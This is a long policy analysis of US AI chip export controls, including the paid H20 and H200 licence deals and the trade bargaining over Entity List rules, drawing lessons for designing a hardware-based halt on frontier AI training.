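# Lessons from the US chip export deals for designing hardware-based AI halts

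## What a hardware-based halt needs and what chip export controls already supply

A hardware-based halt would stop or limit the training of AI models by controlling the chips used for it. Governments would enforce the halt by withholding the chips, permission to use them, or electricity. No government has built such a system. The closest existing one is the US system of export controls on AI chips, which has restricted sales of the most powerful processors to China since October 2022. In 2025 and 2026 the US government started to license some of those sales in return for a share of the revenue, and it suspended or eased other chip restrictions as part of trade bargaining with Beijing. A halt would probably depend on many of the same agencies, companies and legal powers, so these episodes are useful evidence for designing one.

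### The chips and the firms behind them

Developers use AI chips, mostly graphics processing units, to train models on vast amounts of data and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Both tasks require huge numbers of parallel calculations, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once. This is why proposals to govern AI often focus on hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity; sellers can refuse to supply chips; and engineers can count the calculations a chip performs, which gives a rough measure of how capable the resulting model may be. Data and algorithms are not as easy to detect, withhold or measure.

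The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Fortune (2024) put its share of the chips used for AI development at over 90 per cent, but that figure is old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, now follows five big designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. TSMC of Taiwan has a near-monopoly on making advanced AI chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* explains that these machines use laser pulses to vaporise tiny droplets into plasma at nearly 220,000°C. The plasma gives off light of extremely short wavelength, which mirrors polished to within trillionths of a metre focus on a template of the circuit. The template reflects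 the light onto a silicon wafer.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the stock that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. This concentration helps with a halt because one government can reach most of the owners. But the US government never meant its export controls to restrain these companies, which own most of the world's AI chips.

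### How a US export licence works

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive. For chips, it now does this through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides who may ship them. BIS can also regulate reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between holders within a foreign country.

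A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted destination applies for an export licence, which is permission to ship a described product to a named buyer. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application with no default answer. The biggest relaxation of chip controls so far was a switch from the first policy to the second. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this switch for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 going to buyers in China and Macau, with conditions on supply, customer screening and testing. The rule kept the licence requirement, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely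 to apply when refusal is not the default.

So a government can keep a control on the books and still let the goods through, and it can do this quickly. ECRA exempts such rules from the usual public notice and comment, and BIS put the January rule into force on the day it published it. Tightening a control can take even less procedure. On 9 April 2025, BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the existing limits, by sending the company a letter. When Rhodium Group wrote its research note *Back to the Future* that July, BIS had not yet issued a final rule.

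BIS also restricts buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. A listed firm can try to get round this by using a subsidiary that is not on the list. In mid-2025 BIS was drafting a rule that would automatically cover any company at least half owned by a listed one. Designers can get round the performance limits by engineering a chip to fall below a threshold, while buyers can get round the Entity List by changing their name or ownership.

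### Location, permission and use

To enforce a halt, a government has to know where the chips are, be able to grant or refuse permission to use them, and check what they compute. Export controls give it patchy information about where chips are, let it approve or refuse them only when they are shipped, and give it very little ability to check how they are used.

A hardware-based halt requires knowing where the chips are. BIS has no reliable way to know where they go after the initial export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures, and checks on buyers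 overseas. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. One estimate is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but the true number could be much higher or lower because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists happened to uncover. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

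Congress may change this with the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips carry some mechanism for detecting diversion. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described the act in mid-November as still under negotiation for the annual defence bill. The industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but according to one congressman, Nvidia's representatives said privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Even if the act passes, it would give BIS no information about chips that are never exported, such as those in a Virginia cluster, or about the chips Huawei designs and sells in China.

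Export controls are stronger on permission, but a licence covers only the shipment. If the buyer later breaks its terms, the government can prosecute people but cannot stop the chip. A company that buys chips in the United States to use there needs no export licence. A halt would have to reach chips already installed, and engineers have proposed an operating licence for this, a signed, expiring permission that a chip would need to keep computing. Of the existing controls, those on chipmaking equipment would probably transfer best to a halt, because a government that can withhold lithography machines has some say over how many advanced chips anyone makes next year, wherever the buyer is.

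Export controls contribute least to checking how chips are used. The January 2026 rule does require the foreign buyer to screen its customers and the applicant to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples, but the laboratory only confirms the chips' technical specifications before they ship. Ansari judges that export controls depend on being able to verify end use, detect diversion and block access through cloud services, but do not provide these abilities. The EU's AI Act also lacks a way to verify use. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures.

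Much of what a halt still lacks is the will to act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the tools of a halt by readiness. Tracking shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and imposing controls at the data-centre level all scored high, meaning they face no technical obstacle. Monitoring by mechanisms inside the chip scored low because not even working prototypes existed. Location tracking built into hardware also scored low. That rating now looks too pessimistic, since CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged that regulators could deploy location checks based on a chip's response time at a feasible, though not trivial, cost. CSET also warned that the method has serious weaknesses.

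### Staying ahead and stopping everyone

The larger gap is in purpose, because Washington uses chip controls to stay ahead of a rival. BIS justified the January rule by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the rule's conditions fit that aim. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and may not delay American orders. The system lets American companies train whatever they like, which is part of its purpose.

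A halt would bind that company as well. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese developer caught up. A US-China pact without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to extend to all countries and accept that it gives up the American lead.

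This changes how much leakage a government can tolerate. If each of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips counts as one H100-equivalent, together they make up roughly 2 per cent of the world's stock of 20 million, which a country that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate. But Scher and colleagues would allow nobody more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. On the same rough count, the smuggled chips would fill about 28,000 clusters of that size.

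It also makes flexibility harder to justify. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement defending the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that export controls should evolve with technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Washington has more leverage if Chinese developers run on American chips than if they are driven to Huawei. These are serious arguments about a contest, in which selling an older chip may be sensible, but they do not apply easily to a halt, where an exemption permits more of the activity that the halt is meant to stop. Under a halt, the enforcing state also has a motive to exempt its own companies, which it has little reason to do under export controls.

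A halt must also be adjustable. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable AI every year. Barnett and colleagues also want governments to be able to reverse the halt once they have assurance of safety. Somebody must therefore have the power to change the limit, and the difficulty is letting them do so in response to evidence about risk but not in exchange for payment or diplomatic favours.

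### Building the switch before deciding to use it

The most developed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI, from the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to impose one on demand. They argue that people who disagree about the Halt should still agree that humanity ought to be able to stop. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom is from the campaign organisation PauseAI, reach a similar position in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They call their version a "Compute Pause Button" and count export controls among its parts.

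Both groups want to build the hardware early because there could be political will for a halt before the hardware is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips with them to be in use. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, and every year of untracked sales makes the existing stock of chips harder to find.

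One objection is that such a switch gives governments a great deal of power over a general-purpose technology. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge this and list authoritarian misuse among the risks of their own plan. The export deals suggest a more ordinary worry. If the switch were built before any decision to halt, officials would control it for years and may find it useful for solving other problems.

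### Two ways to trade a restriction

A transactional control is a security restriction that its holder relaxes or tightens in exchange for money or unrelated concessions. The term draws on Rhodium Group, which contrasted transactional controls with "foundational" ones meant to contain China's chip and AI development. Rhodium classed the limits on chipmaking equipment as foundational. Its transactional group included the restrictions on chip-design software that Washington imposed during the 2025 trade dispute and then withdrew.

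A government can bargain with a restriction by selling exemptions, as with the H20 and H200 licences, while keeping the rule in force for everyone who has not paid. It can also threaten to impose a restriction, sometimes imposing it first to have something to give back. Under a halt, selling exemptions leads to more training than the halt was supposed to allow. Threats may not loosen the halt, but they give other states a reason to refuse any hardware that a foreign government can switch off. Khawam already reports that Beijing is reluctant to deepen its dependence on a supply chain that Washington has shown it will use as a weapon.

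Outsiders can rarely tell in advance whether a control is meant as a bargaining chip. Administration officials said in July 2025 that they had always meant the H20 ban as one, but nobody had said so when it began. A designer who uses export control mechanisms for a halt therefore has to ask who can relax it, what they would get in return, and who would notice. For the H200, BIS could relax the control without a comment period, and the return was a 25 per cent tariff for the Treasury. The policy change was public, but a bill to require that Congress be told of each sale before officials approve it is still pending.

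## Keeping money out of the decision: the 15 and 25 per cent chip deals

The US government first put a price on an AI chip licence in August 2025, four months after BIS's April letter restricted the same chip, Nvidia's H20, on security grounds. In July the administration said it would grant licences for the H20 after all, a change that officials linked to talks over rare-earth minerals. In August, although the chip had not changed since April, President Trump announced that Nvidia would have to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes him as saying that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something".

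In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and raised the share to 25 per cent. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify what the 25 per cent was a share of. He promised "the same approach" for AMD, Intel and other companies. The White House then said it would collect the money through a tariff, charged when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan. They would undergo a "security review" there before going on to China.

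Two measures in January 2026 put this into effect. On 14 January, Trump issued Proclamation 11,002, which placed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The BIS rule on case-by-case review, which requires testing in an American laboratory, followed on 15 January. The rule does not mention that the licences came with a 25 per cent charge.

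### One chip's route to China

Suppose Tencent orders one H200, which customs officers value at an illustrative $30,000. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence that names Tencent as the buyer. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. An H20 could go straight from there to China, but the H200 has to go through the United States first. When it arrives, the importer owes a 25 per cent duty of $7,500. The laboratory then checks the chip's specifications, and Nvidia exports it under the licence. Tencent also needs Beijing's permission to import the chip, and Beijing may refuse after the duty is due.

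The importer owes no tariff on an identical H200 on the same plane if it is going to a data centre in Virginia. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies and most consumer and industrial uses, and the commerce secretary can add further exemptions. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would apply to any chip imported for domestic use. Dong argues that in practice it reaches only chips bound for China, which enter the US only because the government requires it.

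The test confirms that a chip is within the permitted limits, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably run it too. The Congressional Research Service cites press reporting that it is "widely accepted" that the review takes place in the United States so that the government can collect its share.

### Three legal objections

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The 15 per cent arrangement conflicted directly with this ban, because Nvidia was to hand over a share of the licensed sales in return for the licences. The 25 per cent charge is harder to challenge, because the government can argue that it is an import duty under a different statute, that it might fall on some chips meant for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Opponents answer that "in connection with"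 is broad enough to cover a charge under another law if officials designed the charge and the licensing to work together. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban. The timing of the two January measures and Trump's own account of the bargain support the opponents' argument.

The second objection is that only Congress can levy taxes. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that recover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. The 15 per cent was plainly a revenue-raising charge, and no tariff statute authorised it. For the 25 per cent, the government can cite Section 232, which the Supreme Court held in 1976 allows the president to impose licence fees on imports. In February 2026, a few weeks after Dong wrote, the court ruled in *Learning Resources v.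 Trump* that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorise tariffs, and observed that Section 232 does.

The remaining dispute is whether this tariff adjusts imports at all. The commerce secretary found that the United States makes too few chips for its own needs, and taxing chips that stop there on their way to China does little to change that. The government's best reply is that the tariff gives companies a reason to manufacture export chips in the United States, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs. A 2024 ruling, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened that deference. The reply also has a factual weakness, because the BIS rule creates the imports that the tariff taxes.

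The third objection comes from the Constitution's Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress could fix the other two defects by passing a law, but not this one. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to activities closely tied to exporting, striking down taxes on bills of lading and on marine insurance for export shipments. It allows a "user fee" that pays for a government service, but courts are less likely to accept that label when the charge rises with the value of the goods, as a 25 per cent tariff does. The government can answer that it collects the tariff when chips enter the country, not when they leave, and that the taxed chips and the exported chips may not be exactly the same chips. It had a better answer for the H20, because those chips went to China from Taiwan and some cases suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving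 the United States.

Routing the chips through the United States made them imports, which gave the government a tariff statute to cite for the charge and put some distance between the charge and the fee ban. But it also made the chips exports from an American state, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether the charge has a basis in statute, whether it breaks the fee ban and whether it violates the Constitution. Dong, who works for the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks the deals are illegal on the first two grounds and may be on the third.

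### Why those who pay do not sue

Nvidia has the clearest injury, since it owes the money, but it has little reason to go to court. If it won, the government could refuse the licences, and three-quarters of the revenue from a sale is better than none. The Chinese buyers have little reason to sue either. Dong expects they would gladly pay an extra 15 or 25 per cent to get the chips.

Anyone else would have to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court could remedy. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs. Huawei and other chipmakers face a new competitor in China. Cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who now rent computing power abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips, American buyers may wait longer for theirs, and states that tax Nvidia's profits may collect less. The competitors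 and the American buyers would have to show that the government would not have issued the licences without the payment, and the main evidence for that is Trump's own remarks. ECRA also bars the usual route for challenging an agency's decisions, so a plaintiff relying on the fee ban would have to show that BIS defied a clear prohibition in the statute.

The Congressional Research Service was less sure than Dong that anyone had standing. Many of the potential plaintiffs Dong identified also have practical reasons not to sue, because they buy their chips from Nvidia or need the administration's goodwill on other matters. By March 2026 the only case the Service mentioned was a Delaware suit by two Nvidia shareholders, who wanted to see company records rather than overturn the deal. Reuters described the arrangement again in November without mentioning a legal challenge, which is weak evidence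 that nobody had brought one. Congress could also intervene, and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would give it a say over each licence. Until a court or Congress acts, the arrangement stays in effect whether or not it is lawful.

A paid exemption from a halt would be even harder to challenge in court than the chip deals. The company that bought it would not want to challenge the price. The extra training would put the public at risk, but American courts rarely hear a plaintiff whose injury is the same as everyone else's.

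### What the licences produced

For months almost nobody outside the government knew how many licences BIS had granted. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes one application in which Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before BIS issued the rule that changed its policy.

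BIS approved only about a quarter of what the companies asked for, which counts against the idea that it would license anything for a fee. Some of the other requests may still have been pending. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the approvals, most of them for blocks of 75,000 chips. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

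Far fewer chips arrived. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

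By then the obstacle was Beijing, which was approving imports one case at a time. Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In early November AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason, but Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) points out that Washington had issued new export restrictions the day before.

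No official figure for the money collected under either deal appears to be public, but Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate for the H200. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that, for the quarter before, Kress had put H200 sales to China at under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue of $89 billion. H200 sales to China over the two quarters therefore total less than $3.3 billion. The table compares the resulting estimate with what the government would have earned if companies had sold every approved chip. It uses the same illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, and then a much higher one of 437,350 yuan per card (about $62,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar). EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives the higher price, which was listed in a university procurement result in October.

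| Basis | Value of chips | Duty at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All 879,868 approved chips at $30,000 | $26.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| All 879,868 approved chips at 437,350 yuan | about $55 billion | about $13.7 billion |
| Nvidia's H200 sales to China, two quarters to 25 October 2026 | under $3.3 billion | under $0.83 billion |
| The reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at $30,000 | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |

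Calculated at the lower price, sales reached at most about an eighth of what BIS had approved. The higher price comes from a buyer in a market short of chips and probably overstates the value customs officers would assess. The estimate of actual sales leaves out AMD and assumes that the duty falls on the price Nvidia charged.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Those 600,000 chips would be worth more than five times everything Nvidia reported selling to China under licence in the two quarters. They would also outnumber the H200s BIS had approved by May, which numbered at most about 580,000 because at least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. Perhaps the two sources overestimated, or BIS approved more over the summer and Nvidia had not yet booked the sales. If the chips did pass through American customs, the Treasury may have collected several billion dollars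 on hardware that never reached its buyers.

The American control allowed nearly 880,000 chips, but most stayed out of China, mainly because the Chinese government wanted to avoid depending on them. The low number of deliveries should not reassure anyone designing a halt, because a company that buys an exemption to train a model is unlikely to have a government that stops it from using the exemption.

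### Would sales keep China dependent?

The administration and Nvidia have a reason for selling that is unrelated to revenue. In his prepared text for the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, Huang wrote that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He had said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country. The argument, which David Sacks also made from the White House, is that developers write their software for the chips they have, and moving it to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. While Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next design, and Washington keeps a supply it can later cut off.

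Critics answer that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI companies immediately and might never make them dependent on American suppliers. A buyer that expects to lose access to American chips will use them as a stopgap while it keeps building its own. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

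Events since January have mostly supported the critics on dependence. Beijing held back the chips even though Chinese companies wanted them badly enough to roughly triple the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China in the year to late October. Sacks and Huang may well have been right about Chinese companies, which would have bought far more if they could, but they seem to have misjudged the Chinese government, which understood the dependence argument as well as they did. Their defenders can fairly reply that a ban would have pushed those companies towards Huawei even faster.

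Neither the case for selling the chips nor the case against it justifies the 25 per cent payment. A tax makes the chips more expensive, which works against the aim of getting Chinese developers used to American chips. And if the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment from Nvidia doesn't make them safer. Someone designing a hardware-based AI halt can therefore accept that some sales were sensible and still object to the payment.

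### How a payment changes the cost of refusing

Suppose an official is deciding whether to allow something risky. Without a payment, the official approves when the benefit *B* is greater than the risk *R*. With a payment *P* to the government, the official approves when *B* + *P* is greater than *R*. The payment turns a refusal into an approval whenever *R* exceeds *B* by less than *P*, even though the risk is unchanged. If the government refused one of BIS's blocks of 75,000 chips, at $30,000 each, it would forgo about $560 million.

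Two features of the chip deals make this worse. The charge is a percentage of the order's value, so the government earns more from bigger orders and from more powerful, more expensive chips. Under a halt, exemptions for those orders would do the most damage, so the reward for approving an exemption would grow with the risk. The payment is also certain and arrives on a known date, while the harm from extra training is uncertain and may fall to a later government.

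In the H20 and H200 cases, the money probably mattered more as a justification than as a motive, because it let Trump present the relaxation of a security control as a gain for the country. Even $6.6 billion is only a little over a tenth of 1 per cent of annual federal revenue, which is more than $5 trillion. Huang's lobbying, the summit with Xi and the argument about dependence also favoured relaxing the controls.

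A halt would involve much larger sums. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, nearly all of it from outside the licensed China trade. A government that charged 25 per cent for exemptions on business of that size would take in about $27 billion a quarter. Once a finance ministry had budgeted for over $100 billion a year in exemption fees, an official who wanted to tighten the halt would have to say which taxes should rise or which programmes should shrink.

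An agency running a halt will still need money for inspectors and laboratories. It can charge applicants a fixed fee to cover the cost of reviewing an application. The government receives this fee whether the application is approved or refused, so *P* drops out of the comparison. A government can also tax AI companies like any other business, but it should avoid payments that depend on permission. It will still have some financial interest in approving applications, since a company that is not allowed to train its next model may earn less and pay less tax, but no particular sum will depend on a particular approval.

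The chip deals also suggest some signs that money is influencing a decision. Trump announced the charge in December, before BIS had written the conditions that were supposed to make the sales safe, and in March the commerce secretary's report on the threat behind the tariff was apparently still unpublished. The charge had no relation to what it cost BIS to review an application. Officials also added a stop to the shipping route, at a place where the government could collect the charge. An outsider could have noticed all of this by the end of January 2026. The number of approvals was much harder to find out. The public learned it only because a committee chairman from the president's own party chose to publish a table that was already six months old.

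## Keeping the halt out of trade talks: how listings and chip rules were exchanged

A government can also trade away a security control for something it wants from another government, rather than for money. US officials have bargained with restrictions on Chinese technology companies since at least 2018, and in 2025 they also bargained with rules on AI chips and the companies that buy them. Some of these exchanges are well documented. In other cases, officials called a decision a trade only afterwards, or relaxed a control for reasons that had little to do with China.

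### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also banned ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, but suspended the ban on condition that the company kept to the settlement. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and had paid them bonuses, so it activated the ban. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

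Xi Jinping asked Trump to look into the case. On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that China was losing too many jobs and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. The next day he linked this to "the larger trade deal" he was negotiating. ZTE then agreed to a second settlement, under which it would pay another $1 billion, replace its board and accept compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, three months after activating it, but kept a new ten-year ban in reserve in case ZTE broke the settlement.

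China's side of the bargain is less clear. Beijing dropped an anti-dumping investigation into American sorghum that May, but the two countries began their tariff war in July anyway. In June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban. Congress removed that provision from the final act, leaving the bargain in place. The same act contained ECRA, which gave BIS its present powers.

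BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, days after trade talks broke down. A week later Trump called the company very dangerous and, in the same remarks, said he could imagine including it in a trade deal. At the G20 summit in Osaka that June, he met Xi and announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again. Xi agreed to resume the talks, and Trump said China would buy more American farm goods.

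The president had publicly offered to trade the control, but the exchange was only partly carried out. BIS approved some sales to Huawei from November 2019 but left it on the list, and the trade deal the two governments signed in January 2020 did not cover Huawei. Later in 2020, a year after the offer, BIS tightened the control by extending it to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC.

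### Chips for rare earths

By 2025 China had a much stronger means of pressure in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motor magnets and many other things. China refines most of the world's supply, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for several of them in retaliation for American measures. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

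Washington answered in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. The two sides met in London in June, Beijing agreed to issue more rare-earth licences, and BIS withdrew the software restrictions at the start of July. Two weeks later the administration announced that it would license the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the government had used the H20 as a negotiating chip in its talks with China.

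In June, however, Bessent had told senators that there was no quid pro quo of chips for rare earths. The terms may have changed over the following month, or officials may have decided to allow the H20 for other reasons and then described the decision as a successful trade, which sounds better than a reversal. Jensen Huang had met Trump a few days before the announcement, and Lutnick also defended the sales that week by arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. The officials' statements are good evidence that the H20 was part of the talks, but weaker evidence that the talks were why they allowed the sales.

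China has similar control over the supply of other minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in products from chips to military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A government enforcing a halt through chips would face this kind of pressure for as long as its factories needed the minerals.

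### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies that it had been drafting that summer. Under this Affiliates Rule, a company at least half owned by listed firms faced the same licence requirements as its owners, even if BIS had never named it. The rule combined listed firms' stakes, so it covered a distributor owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 25 per cent by another. It also made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers.

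On 9 October China announced a much wider set of rare-earth controls. They covered some goods made outside China with small amounts of Chinese material, much as US rules cover foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing also added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, but the two presidents agreed a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

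Trump agreed to lower tariffs and to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. Xi agreed to pause the October controls, resume purchases of American soybeans and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The White House included the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in its published list of American commitments, so it was explicitly part of the bargain.

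BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after it had been in force for six weeks. BIS could have limited the suspension to Chinese affiliates but applied it worldwide, and the Entity List also names companies in Russia, Iran and many other countries. An agreement with Beijing therefore removed a restriction on the subsidiaries of Russian companies, even though the Russian government was not a party to it and gave nothing in return.

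The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. In September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the whole truce to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com. On 5 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January as well. BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not consider public comments on the original rule.

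China matched it within days. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing also set 10 January as the end of its pause on new rare-earth controls. China suspended for another two months its ban on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. The Chinese commerce ministry attributed that decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

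The Affiliates Rule is still not in force. BIS considered it necessary for national security in September 2025 and has kept it on the books for more than a year, but its return depends on the trade timetable for tariffs and soybeans.

### A new rule during the truce

On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen for another meeting with Xi, BIS filed a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chinese developers that could not import a chip could often rent it in Malaysia or Thailand. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

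The law firm Morrison Foerster set out the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also requires a licence anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s.

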